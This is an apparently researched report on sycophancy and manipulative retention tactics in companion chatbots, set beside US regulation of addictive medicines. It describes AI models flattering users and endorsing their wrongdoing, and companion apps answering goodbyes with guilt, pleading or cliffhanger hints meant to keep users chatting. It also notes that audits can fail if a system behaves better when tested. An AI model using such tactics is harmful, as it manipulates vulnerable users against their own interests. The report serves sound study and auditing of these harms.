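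OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The episode is good evidence that training a model on user approval can make it more sycophantic without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of revenue, because OpenAI was not paid for each thumbs-up.

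OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when other results were good. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users found the new model cold, and OpenAI made it warmer within days.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using it each week.

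OpenAI also gained a new source of revenue in early 2026, when it began showing advertisements to some American users of ChatGPT. It promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. If it keeps the second promise, an hour of emotional conversation uses computing power but brings in no advertising revenue. Outsiders cannot easily check the first promise, because it concerns the metrics staff use to choose between versions of ChatGPT.

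### What sycophancy does to the person who hears it

People's liking for sycophancy matters more because sycophancy can harm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Readers may sometimes judge too harshly, but that is unlikely to explain so much disagreement.

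The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The October 2025 preprint reports that those who talked to the sycophantic one ended up about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

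The effect persisted when Cheng and colleagues gave the same advice in a more neutral tone, so in their experiments agreement caused the harm even without a friendly manner. This helps separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy, which Kirk and colleagues' trial could not do because its warmer models were also more sycophantic.

The word "dependence" in the study's title overstates the evidence. Participants trusted the chatbot and said they would return to it, but the study did not measure whether they became distressed without it or gave up other support. The study is better evidence of a problem with training chatbots on user ratings. Participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise, so a company that trained its model on those ratings would get more such advice. People who stop apologising may also have fewer people left to talk to, but the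 study was too short to show this.

### Goodbyes in six companion apps

The most direct evidence of retention tactics comes from how companion apps respond when people try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose to more than half in the longest conversations.

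They then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, a language model, simulated the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 answers from each app, and two people separately judged whether each was manipulative.

| App | Goodbyes that met manipulation | Showed advertisements |
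|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app with no advertisements or paid extras, run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", although they came from a simulated user.

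Six apps are too few to establish a link between advertising and manipulation. The two apps with the most manipulation showed advertisements, as one would expect if advertising rewards longer use. But Chai also showed advertisements, and it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps, even though it had published a paper on training chatbots for engagement.

It is also unclear who was responsible for the manipulative lines. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of those characters. Harrison Dupré mentions one on Character.AI called "Cold Mafia Husband". A character like that might seize the user's arm because its author wanted a possessive husband, even if the company did nothing to encourage it. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the behaviour comes from training, written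 instructions or something else.

### How long people stayed, and what it cost the company

To measure the effect of these lines, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

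| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Hostile replies | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.23 | – | 45.6 |
| Hinting at something still to tell | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 | 4.1% | 43.0 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 | 32.6% | 73.8 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 | 10.9% | 60.2 |
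| Complaining that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 | 6.4% | 47.9 |
| Pleading not to be abandoned | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 | 20.8% | 70.0 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used two tactics. The experiments left out a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3.2%. Hostile replies are a share of those participants who wrote back.)

All five tactics kept people longer. The hint, which the researchers worded as "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," had the strongest effect. It produced the headline figure of 14 times more engagement, measured in messages. That ratio is so large mainly because people who got a neutral answer sent almost no messages. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

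Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other tactics produced. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained either effect. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative answer, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% were polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an existing bond.

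Those who think the danger is overstated could make a good argument from these figures. A manipulative answer added about 40 seconds on average, weighted by how common each tactic was in the apps. If 12% to 23% of conversations include a goodbye and 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative answer, the average gain is two to three and a half seconds per conversation, too little to make a company rich.

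However, goodbyes are most common in long conversations, so heavy users like Owen would see these lines most often. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and most probably had nothing urgent to do, whereas someone late for work might ignore the hint. Someone lonely at midnight might stay for an hour, but the experiment capped the extra time at ten minutes.

The risk to the company depended on the tactic. Refusing to let people go and pleading with them raised their intent to quit by 24 to 28 points. These tactics also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. Hinting that there was more to tell had no significant effect on any of these measures. However, the neutral reply used for comparison in this part of the study was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", and the hint might have looked worse against a friendlier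 goodbye.

### The pressures in the other direction

Many businesses could make more money from their customers in the short term but choose not to, because the customers would leave, complain or sue. Companion companies face the same pressures. One participant in the farewell study posted Jessie's answer on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny" and compared it to bad relationships. Public ridicule helped get the GPT-4o update withdrawn within three days, faster than any regulator could have acted.

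Liability has also had some effect. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters in 2025, after several families sued. It settled a group of those cases in 2026 and named legal costs among the reasons for its bankruptcy. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General filed a complaint alleging that the company designed its characters to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

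These pressures work best against crude behaviour. People punish a chatbot that refuses to let them leave, but the tactic that kept them longest did no measurable damage to the company. Similarly, users noticed when GPT-4o became absurdly flattering, but they might never have complained about a smaller change. A company that responded only to complaints would stop its chatbot from pleading with users to stay, but would still let it use hints to keep them there.

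Customers also put pressure on a company by leaving, and dependent customers are the least able to leave. If Ruth finds her chatbot needy, she deletes it, but Owen may find his just as needy and keep using it. The company would see in its figures that Ruth had left, but Owen's continued use would look like satisfaction. Opioid makers had a similar problem, because they could not tell from sales figures whether people were buying the drugs for relief or because of addiction. The farewell study does not show how large this problem is, because it measured only what participants said they would do, and they had no bond with the chatbot.

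Lawsuits usually come after someone has been badly hurt, and the company may be unable to pay. Character.AI entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Reputation and liability probably remove the worst tactics from large, well-known products, but they do less to stop subtle tactics or small apps that can close and reopen under another name.

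### Telling warmth from a retention tactic

Suppose Owen tells a chatbot at one in the morning that he is going to bed. If it replies, "Sleep well, I enjoyed this," the message is warm and lets him go. "Before you go, there's something I've never told anyone" may sound just as warm, but it gives him a reason to stay up. An auditor should look at when such a line appears and what it does, because counting affectionate words would not separate the two replies.

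The auditor could begin with simulated users, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and compare the chatbot's answers to a goodbye with its answers from the middle of the same conversation. Affection at the end means little if the companion is affectionate throughout. If it becomes needy mainly when people try to leave, cancel a subscription or use the app less, the neediness is probably there to keep them. The auditor could also check what triggers the messages that the app sends unprompted. An "I miss you" sent only to people whose use has dropped is a retention tactic, unlike a morning greeting that the user asked for.

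The test should cover the company's default character as well as characters that users have written. If only characters written as possessive husbands cling, the auditor should step out of the story and write plainly that the user has to go. A user who chose such a character may enjoy the clinging as part of the fiction, but the character should stop when the user asks.

An audit also needs enough goodbyes to detect rare manipulation. Flourish produced no manipulative answers in 200 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, an auditor would need about 3,000 goodbyes without a manipulative answer. Simulated users make a test of that size easy to run, but its result is reliable only if the company does not recognise the test and behave better during it.

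Tests with simulated users cannot show what real people want. To find out, the company would have to remove the suspected tactic for a randomly chosen half of its users and ask everyone a few weeks later how satisfied they were, how they were sleeping and whether they had stayed longer than they meant to. If people without the tactic spent less time on the app and were just as happy, the extra time had mostly served the company. If they missed it, the auditor should be willing to accept that the tactic was a form of warmth. The farewell study provides some early evidence. People who got the hint stayed much longer than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

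Asking people in advance how they want their companion to respond when they say goodnight would also help. If Owen asks at noon for a short goodbye and the app gives him a cliffhanger at one in the morning, it is working against a choice he made with a clear head.

The most useful evidence may be in the company's own records. A company that tests changes on live users will usually have recorded which versions it compared, which figures it looked at and why it chose the winner. If an auditor found that a new goodbye message had increased time in the app but left satisfaction unchanged, and that the company had released it to everyone, the auditor could conclude that the message was meant to keep users in the app longer.

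## How addictive medicines are controlled, and with what results

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its evidence on abuse and dependence. If the FDA approves the drug, further controls limit who can get it and what the company may claim about it. These controls have not always worked. More than 800,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, according to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Illegally made fentanyl caused most of the recent deaths, but the epidemic began with prescription painkillers. One of them, OxyContin, was in the strictest legal category for medicines from the day it went on sale.

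### Testing and approval

A drug's abuse potential is how likely people are to take it deliberately, even once, for a psychological or physical effect they want rather than as treatment. FDA's *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) sets out how a company should test for it. The company first checks whether the drug acts on the brain, partly by testing whether it binds to any of dozens of sites there, including those where opioids act. If it does, researchers usually train rats to press one lever after a known drug of abuse and another after a placebo, then watch which lever they press after the new drug. They also check whether the rats will work to give themselves more of it.

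If these tests or early clinical trials produce warning signs, such as patients reporting euphoria, the company will probably have to run a study in people who already take drugs recreationally. Participants typically receive the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on different days, without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each.

Companies test for physical dependence separately from the potential for abuse, by stopping the drug and looking for withdrawal symptoms. The FDA distinguishes the two because antidepressants and some blood-pressure medicines can cause withdrawal even though people rarely abuse them.

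This testing is meant to stop drugs that people will misuse from reaching pharmacies as ordinary medicines. It can show that recreational users like a new painkiller about as much as oxycodone, but not how many patients with back pain will be addicted to it after three years.

The FDA then decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, such as severe pain that needs treatment around the clock. This step should keep out drugs that don't work or that do their intended patients more harm than good. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the FDA has generally reviewed opioids the same way as other drugs. That approach misses some of the harm, because clinical trials don't cover people who misuse opioids without a prescription, such as a teenager who takes his grandmother's tablets, and there are many of them.

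### Schedules, labels and prescriptions

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs with abuse potential into five schedules. The health department first assesses eight factors:

- the drug's potential for abuse
- its effects on the body
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
- the risk to public health
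- how likely it is to cause dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug that the law already controls

FDA staff write this analysis, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) makes the final decision. But under the U.S. Code (2011), if the health department recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA must do so.

| Schedule | Legal test | Example | Refills |
|---|---|---|---|
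| I | High abuse potential, no accepted medical use | Heroin | No ordinary prescriptions |
| II | High abuse potential, accepted medical use | Oxycodone | None |
| III | Lower abuse potential than I and II | Hydrocodone with paracetamol, until 2014 | Up to five in six months |
| IV | Lower than III | Benzodiazepines such as Valium | Up to five in six months |
| V | Lower than IV | Some cough medicines with codeine | As the prescriber authorises |

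The schedules make the more dangerous drugs harder to get. A prescription requirement means a doctor has to approve the drug, and a ban on refills gives that doctor a chance to notice if a patient keeps running out early.

A drug's label is the official information for prescribers. For a controlled drug, it must identify the patients most at risk of abusing it, describe how much of it, taken over what period, may lead to dependence, and explain how to treat withdrawal. For the most serious risks, the FDA can require a boxed warning at the top of the label. The label also limits promotion, since a company may promote a drug only for its approved uses and may not play down its risks. European countries forbid companies to advertise prescription medicines to the public. *Health(care) in the Crisis* reports that only the United States and New Zealand allow such advertising.

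Some drugs also have a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, under a law that Congress passed in 2007. These programmes are for drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks only if people use them carefully, and may require the company to offer training to doctors or sell only through certified pharmacies. States also run databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, so that a doctor can see whether a patient is already getting the same drug from somebody else.

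After approval, the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm, because trials are too small and too short to reveal everything. It can then change the label, demand more studies or seek the drug's withdrawal.

### OxyContin's label and its sales force

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. Each tablet released oxycodone over 12 hours, so it held a larger dose than an ordinary tablet. OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, had not shown that the drug was safer or more effective than the short-acting oxycodone already on sale. But the original label included the statement that its delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", as quoted in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021).

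The FDA has since explained that it accepted this because it thought a slowly absorbed drug would give no immediate rush, and because it had seen few reports of abuse of MS Contin, a similar morphine tablet on sale since 1987. Neither reason was based on a test of whether people would abuse OxyContin. People could get the whole dose at once by crushing the tablet. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective in Light of the Opioid* notes that, when OxyContin was launched, it was already known that crushing a tablet made 68% of the drug available. The label's own warning about crushing and injecting the tablets undermined the reassurance it gave elsewhere.

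*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) describes the reassurance as central to Purdue's marketing campaign. Purdue increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and its list of target doctors from 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Sales representatives earned an average salary of $55,000 and could get a bonus of up to $240,000. Purdue also relied on a short letter from 1980 that reported very little addiction among hospital patients. Purdue implied that the letter was evidence about people who took opioids at home for months, which it was not, and hundreds of academic papers made the same mistake.

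Controls on promotion did little to stop this. Purdue didn't submit its early promotional videos to the FDA for review, and the FDA didn't strengthen the label's warnings until 2001, five years after the launch. *Pills and the damage done* recounts that by 2003 the DEA had concluded that Purdue's marketing had "very much exacerbated" abuse of the drug. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the risk of addiction and paid just over $600 million, about a fifth of OxyContin's 2010 sales. Prosecutors had recommended felony charges against three executives, but the Justice Department let them plead guilty to misdemeanours and sealed the evidence, according to ProMarket. So doctors kept prescribing without seeing most of what the investigators had found.

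The FDA had its own reasons for finding the theory of slow release convincing, so Purdue did not simply fool it. The FDA's mistake was to let the company advertise the theory as a safety feature before anyone had tested it. The agency could have asked recreational users to crush the tablets and rate the effect, which is roughly the test it now expects from companies that claim a tablet deters abuse.

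A paperwork requirement worked much better. When OxyContin was launched, a handful of states made doctors write prescriptions for strong opioids on triplicate forms, with one copy going to the government. Purdue's research, quoted in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, found that doctors in these states worried about official scrutiny and thought the forms were a nuisance. Alpert and other economists found that in the years after the launch, pharmacies there received about half as much OxyContin per person as elsewhere, and overdose deaths grew more slowly. The requirement did not depend on how dangerous anyone judged OxyContin to be, so it still worked when that judgement turned out to be wrong.

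### Moving hydrocodone to a stricter schedule

Hydrocodone combined with paracetamol, sold under names such as Vicodin, was one of the most widely prescribed medicines in the United States. A petitioner asked the DEA in 1999 to move these products from Schedule III to Schedule II, and the DEA did so in October 2014. The main practical change was that patients could no longer get refills.

Walley (2016), in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*, summarises a study of a large national pharmacy database. In the 12 months after the DEA tightened controls on these products, hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 22% and tablets by 16%. Prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by 4.9%, which only partly offset the fall. *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products*, a separate analysis of 9.2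 million people with commercial insurance, found that hydrocodone prescribing fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015.

Some doctors responded to the change by writing fewer but larger prescriptions. The number of prescriptions fell by 22% but the number of tablets fell by only 16%, so the average prescription grew by about 8%. Habbouche, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery*, found the same thing among surgical patients in Michigan, whose first prescription grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets. Surgeons apparently prescribed more at the start because they could no longer authorise a refill, and this left some patients with unused tablets.

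Before-and-after figures like these also exaggerate the rule's effect, because opioid prescribing was already declining. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management in End-of-Life Lung Cancer* found that prescribing to dying lung cancer patients declined steadily over several years but did not drop significantly when the rule took effect.

The rule affected some patients with an obvious need for pain relief. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices Among Older Breast Cancer* reports that hydrocodone use among older women with early breast cancer fell from about 55% to 40%, while use of other opioids rose from 43% to 50%. The largest increase was in tramadol, a Schedule IV drug. The change may have suited many of these women, but prescription records don't show whether their pain was under control.

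Rescheduling therefore reduced the supply of hydrocodone, though probably by somewhat less than the headline figures. None of these studies shows that it reduced addiction or overdose.

### The tablet that was harder to crush

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was difficult to crush or dissolve. The new version gave the same pain relief when swallowed whole, but deterred people who wanted to snort or inject it. The maker of another painkiller, Talwin, had tried a similar approach in 1982 by adding a drug that blocked the high if people injected it. Misuse of Talwin fell sharply, but cheap heroin was becoming more available at the time, so DiMario and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the fall the new pill caused.

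They also examined Purdue's internal documents and concluded that the company developed its new tablet mainly to protect its patents and keep out generic competitors. Purdue slowed the work after winning a patent case in 2006 and resumed it when regulation was about to change in its favour. The tablet may still have worked, but these motives are a reason to be careful with Purdue's claims about public health.

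The tablet did reduce misuse of OxyContin, which fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues compared states to test whether the first change had caused the second. Until 2010, heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Afterward they rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if people were giving up OxyContin for heroin. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse went with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000. Applying their estimates to the whole country, they attribute as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new tablet. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the additional heroin deaths cancelled out the lives saved. A second team reached a similar conclusion,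 quoted in Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018), that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death".

Interviews with users make this plausible. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third of whom had replaced it with other drugs. Just 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. Of those who had replaced OxyContin, 70% had switched to heroin, but that is only about 35 people, and everyone surveyed was in treatment.

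Zhang and Guth dispute the link to heroin. Using newly public DEA sales records, they found that OxyContin made up just 3% of the oxycodone tablets sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone that people could still crush. They estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in the cities where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Heroin deaths later rose in places with a lot of generic oxycodone, though the increase was not statistically significant until 2012. When they left out generics, they got the earlier result, with OxyContin apparently driving people to heroin.

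This is a serious objection, because an analysis that leaves out most of the market may attribute to OxyContin the effect of drugs sold alongside it. But their measure of generic misuse also has a weakness, because the national drug survey did not ask about generic oxycodone and they relied instead on answers about Percocet, a branded combination of oxycodone and paracetamol. *Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths* reports that heroin deaths rose by 45% nationally between 2010 and 2011, which fits the timing of the reformulation better than it fits a delay until 2012.

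Data from West Virginia do not settle the question, because there was no comparison state, the dates being compared were close together, and the result depends too much on how shipments are measured. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments and the release of*, tested which date best explained the growing share of opioid deaths that involved illegal drugs. The peak in shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets, in the third quarter of 2011, fitted better than the reformulation a year earlier. But when they measured shipments by strength instead of number of tablets, the peak moved to late 2012, and with a six-month lag the reformulation fitted better than this later peak.

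The two sides disagree about heroin, but both found that the new tablet did not reduce overdose deaths overall. The reformulation removed only one of the ways people could misuse oxycodone.

Reformulating a drug can also change how people take it. When Endo made its painkiller Opana ER harder to crush and snort, many users began to inject it, which contributed to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, its first such request over the abuse of an opioid on sale, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in Mostly Medicaid's *DEA announces largest prescription drug bust in history*. The FDA had often approved abuse-deterrent opioids without independent advice, convening outside advisers for only four of the 11 it had approved since 2010, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Timeline of FDA Approval of Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2016).

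### Training for doctors and prescription databases

In 2012 the FDA required the makers of OxyContin and similar long-acting opioids to run a joint risk programme. The companies paid for courses on safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take them. The goal was for 60% of the roughly 320,000 doctors and others who prescribed these drugs to complete a course by 2017. About 88,000 (28%) did.

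In 2020, James Heyward and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reviewed the FDA's records of the programme and found that after five years neither the FDA nor the companies could tell whether it had reduced inappropriate prescribing or improved patients' health. The companies had mostly surveyed doctors about what they knew, and had no good comparison with doctors who had not taken part. The health department's inspector general criticised the programme on similar grounds that year. The programme may have done some good, but the FDA had not required the companies to evaluate it in a way that would show whether it had.

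A stricter programme covered fast-acting fentanyl products for cancer pain. These products can kill someone who is not already used to opioids, so doctors had to enrol and confirm that they understood the danger. Yet the same Johns Hopkins group found, from figures the companies had given the FDA, that about 35% to 55% of patients were not used to opioids. The FDA had evidence that the safeguard was failing and was slow to act.

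Prescription databases have worked better, but only where doctors have to use them. Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey compared states over time using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Laws requiring doctors to check the database reduced the share of patients getting opioids from five or more prescribers by about 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies by about 15%. Where checking was optional, the databases had no detectable effect.

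It is less clear whether the databases save lives. David Fink and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2018 and found weak evidence that the databases reduced fatal overdoses. But of the six studies that looked at heroin, three found that heroin overdoses rose after a database was introduced. When a doctor discovers that a patient has four other prescribers, the database does nothing to encourage the doctor to offer treatment for addiction rather than send the patient away.

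### Benzodiazepines and a warning that came late

Benzodiazepines, such as Valium and Xanax, relieve anxiety, insomnia and seizures. They came into use in the 1960s and largely replaced barbiturates, which are much more dangerous in overdose, so this switch saved lives.

In 1961, a year after the first benzodiazepine went on sale, Leo Hollister and colleagues found the first clear sign of dependence when they abruptly stopped very high doses in 11 psychiatric patients. Ten developed new symptoms, and two had seizures. By the early 1980s, researchers had shown that patients on ordinary doses could also suffer withdrawal. In 1988 Britain's drug safety committee advised doctors to limit treatment to two to four weeks. American labels mentioned dependence, but the FDA did not judge these warnings inadequate until 2020, when it required a boxed warning about abuse, addiction, dependence and withdrawal.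 By then, American pharmacies were filling about 92 million benzodiazepine prescriptions a year.

One reason for the delay may be that most of these patients were not drug abusers in the legal sense. They took what their doctors prescribed, felt worse when they stopped, and often concluded that their anxiety had come back. Tests of abuse potential measure whether people enjoy a drug, so they can miss the danger to people who mainly want to avoid withdrawal. Detecting that danger requires following ordinary patients for months and then seeing what happens when they stop.

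In 1989 New York began requiring triplicate prescriptions for benzodiazepines to reduce their use. The same kind of form later limited prescribing of OxyContin. Benzodiazepine use among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, fell by more than half. But Michael Weintraub and colleagues found that doctors turned to older sedatives, many of them more dangerous. Prescriptions for meprobamate rose by 125% and those for chloral hydrate by 136%, with no such increase in the rest of the country. Benzodiazepines are associated with falls in older people, but when Anita Wagner and colleagues compared New York with New Jersey, which had no such rule, they found no reduction in hip fractures.

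The prescription forms were much the same for both drugs, but OxyContin was new, so they mainly discouraged doctors from starting patients on it. The forms for benzodiazepines affected millions of existing patients, many of whom still needed something for anxiety or sleep, and some of whom were already dependent. Regulators who act before a drug becomes popular do not have to deal with withdrawal, so a drug's early years are the best time to act, although that is also when there is the least evidence.

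### When a restriction saves lives

Whether a restriction reduces deaths depends on how many people move to something else and how dangerous that is. Let m be the share of people giving up the restricted drug who take up a substitute, and let k be how many times deadlier the substitute is. Among these people, the restriction saves lives only if

m × k < 1

Suppose a restriction leads 1,000 people to give up a drug that would have killed five of them in a year. If 700 switch to a drug twice as deadly, seven will die, so the restriction will have increased deaths. If only 300 switch, three will die. In the survey of OxyContin users, 70% of those who replaced it chose heroin. At that rate, the benefit would disappear if heroin were only about 1.4 times as deadly as misused OxyContin, and it is very probably deadlier than that.

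The formula leaves out people who never start. If a drug is hard to get or hard to misuse, fewer teenagers will try it in later years. Studies that end three or four years after a restriction capture most of the switching but little of this benefit, so they may underestimate the restriction's net benefit. The formula also omits patients who lose a medicine that was helping them. For a companion chatbot, the substitute could be a friend, a general assistant or a worse app, so k could be well below or well above one.

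A regulator can also try to reduce m directly. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Alpert argued that cutting off a single drug may not be enough, and that treating the demand for opioids could work better. The main treatments are methadone and buprenorphine, which are also opioids and are tightly controlled. While taking them, people with opioid addiction die at less than half the usual rate. If these treatments had been easy to get in 2010, some people who could no longer crush their OxyContin might have sought treatment instead of switching to heroin.

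## Deciding whether chatbots should be controlled like medicines

In the United States, a company can release a companion chatbot without first showing any regulator that it is safe. Some lawyers and psychiatrists want to change this by borrowing from drug regulation.

### The case for approval and recall

The law professor Gaia Bernstein makes the fullest proposal in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026). She argues that companion chatbots do harm in three ways: they lack safeguards against behavior such as encouraging suicide, their design fosters dependence, and they may replace human relationships, especially for children. Companies have to test medicines before selling them but can sell software untested, on the assumption that it doesn't affect health. Bernstein thinks the evidence about social media has disproved that assumption. She wants regulators to judge a product by its effect on health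 rather than its stated purpose.

Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion had adequate safeguards, did not foster excessive use and did not displace human relationships. A company that was refused approval could reapply. The FDA first responds to more than a third of drug applications with a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. For companions already on sale, regulators would rely mainly on recalls. They rarely have to order one, because companies usually act first when they know an order is possible. A chatbot's maker could fix the fault with a software update, as some carmakers already do.

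Bernstein's economic argument is that a company that made its chatbot safer on its own would lose users to clingier rivals. A minimum safety standard for all companies would remove that disadvantage. The evidence supports her on warmth and subtle tactics, which users like or at least don't punish. But users do punish chatbots that plead or refuse to let them go, so a company could probably drop those tactics on its own.

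She also argues that bills barring minors from companion chatbots, such as the proposed federal GUARD Act, are in effect recalls, since a company could return with a safer design. This argument is less convincing because a chatbot that may not simulate a human relationship is no longer a companion, whereas a carmaker that repairs faulty brakes still has a car to sell. Keeping companions away from 15-year-olds may be right, but supporters should defend the policy as a ban.

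She also cites a finding that a lack of social connection is about as harmful as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. This applies to chatbots only if they cause isolation, and the evidence that they do is still weak.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, explain why AI might be more addictive than older media. Even TikTok depends on videos made by people, whereas generative AI can produce endless material to suit one person. Users who want an AI to care about them also write in ways that draw caring replies from it, which creates an "echo chamber of affection". The researchers fear that people who get used to taking without giving will become worse at dealing with anyone who has needs of their own. They presented this as a prediction and called for research. The later trials support only the claim that attachment grows.

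The Psychiatric Times commentary *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) compares free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples and calls dependence on them "probably lifelong". It gives no evidence for this, and about a quarter of those who answered the one-year Character.AI follow-up had stopped using the app. Its more measured clinical advice is that chatbot companionship is a bad idea for under-18s, dangerous for people with severe mental illness, and potentially helpful for other adults, particularly older people. It also says it is far too early to add a diagnosis of chatbot addiction.

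### Comparing a companion with a drug

Relationship-seeking behaviour is a reasonable candidate for the active ingredient in companion chatbots. When Kirk and colleagues increased this behaviour in a model, people became more attached. But the model also became more sycophantic, and the topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. A regulator who controlled only warmth would therefore leave much of the effect in place.

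The comparison with medicines is weaker for dose. Hours of use are the obvious measure, but people choose their own hours, and Fang and colleagues could not show that longer use caused the worse outcomes associated with it. Warmth could serve as the dose instead, but attachment was strongest at a moderate level. A legal maximum above that level would remove only the warmer models, which people found less appealing.

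Nobody has shown that users develop tolerance to chatbots. The warm models' ratings fell slightly, but this could be boredom, and participants were on a fixed timetable, so they had no chance to seek more time with the models.

Supporters of the comparison are more confident about withdrawal. In the Brookings webinar *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke said that young users become nervous when they lose access, and likened this to drug and alcohol addiction. Psychiatric Times similarly describes the users who were angry about GPT-5 as needing "their fix". Those users may just have preferred the old model. A trial that paused access for randomly chosen users could distinguish withdrawal from preference, but no one has run one yet.

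The comparison works well for individual vulnerability. Most people who take opioids for pain do not become addicted, and most people who use companion chatbots do not seem to be seriously harmed. Doctors know some warning signs for opioid addiction, such as a past addiction. Researchers know that people with few close friends are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but not which of them it will hurt.

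Companion chatbots also have a benefit to weigh, since they relieve loneliness for at least a week. But the FDA treats it as a warning sign when recreational drug users enjoy a new painkiller, and the same test would count against the best companions because enjoyment is much of their purpose. A better test would look for distress when access ends, or for people still wanting to use a companion after their enjoyment has faded.

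A medicine is a fixed product, but a companion chatbot varies between users. Two people with the same app may have companions with different personas and memories, and users write some of the characters themselves. The regulator would therefore have to approve a huge range of possible conversations.

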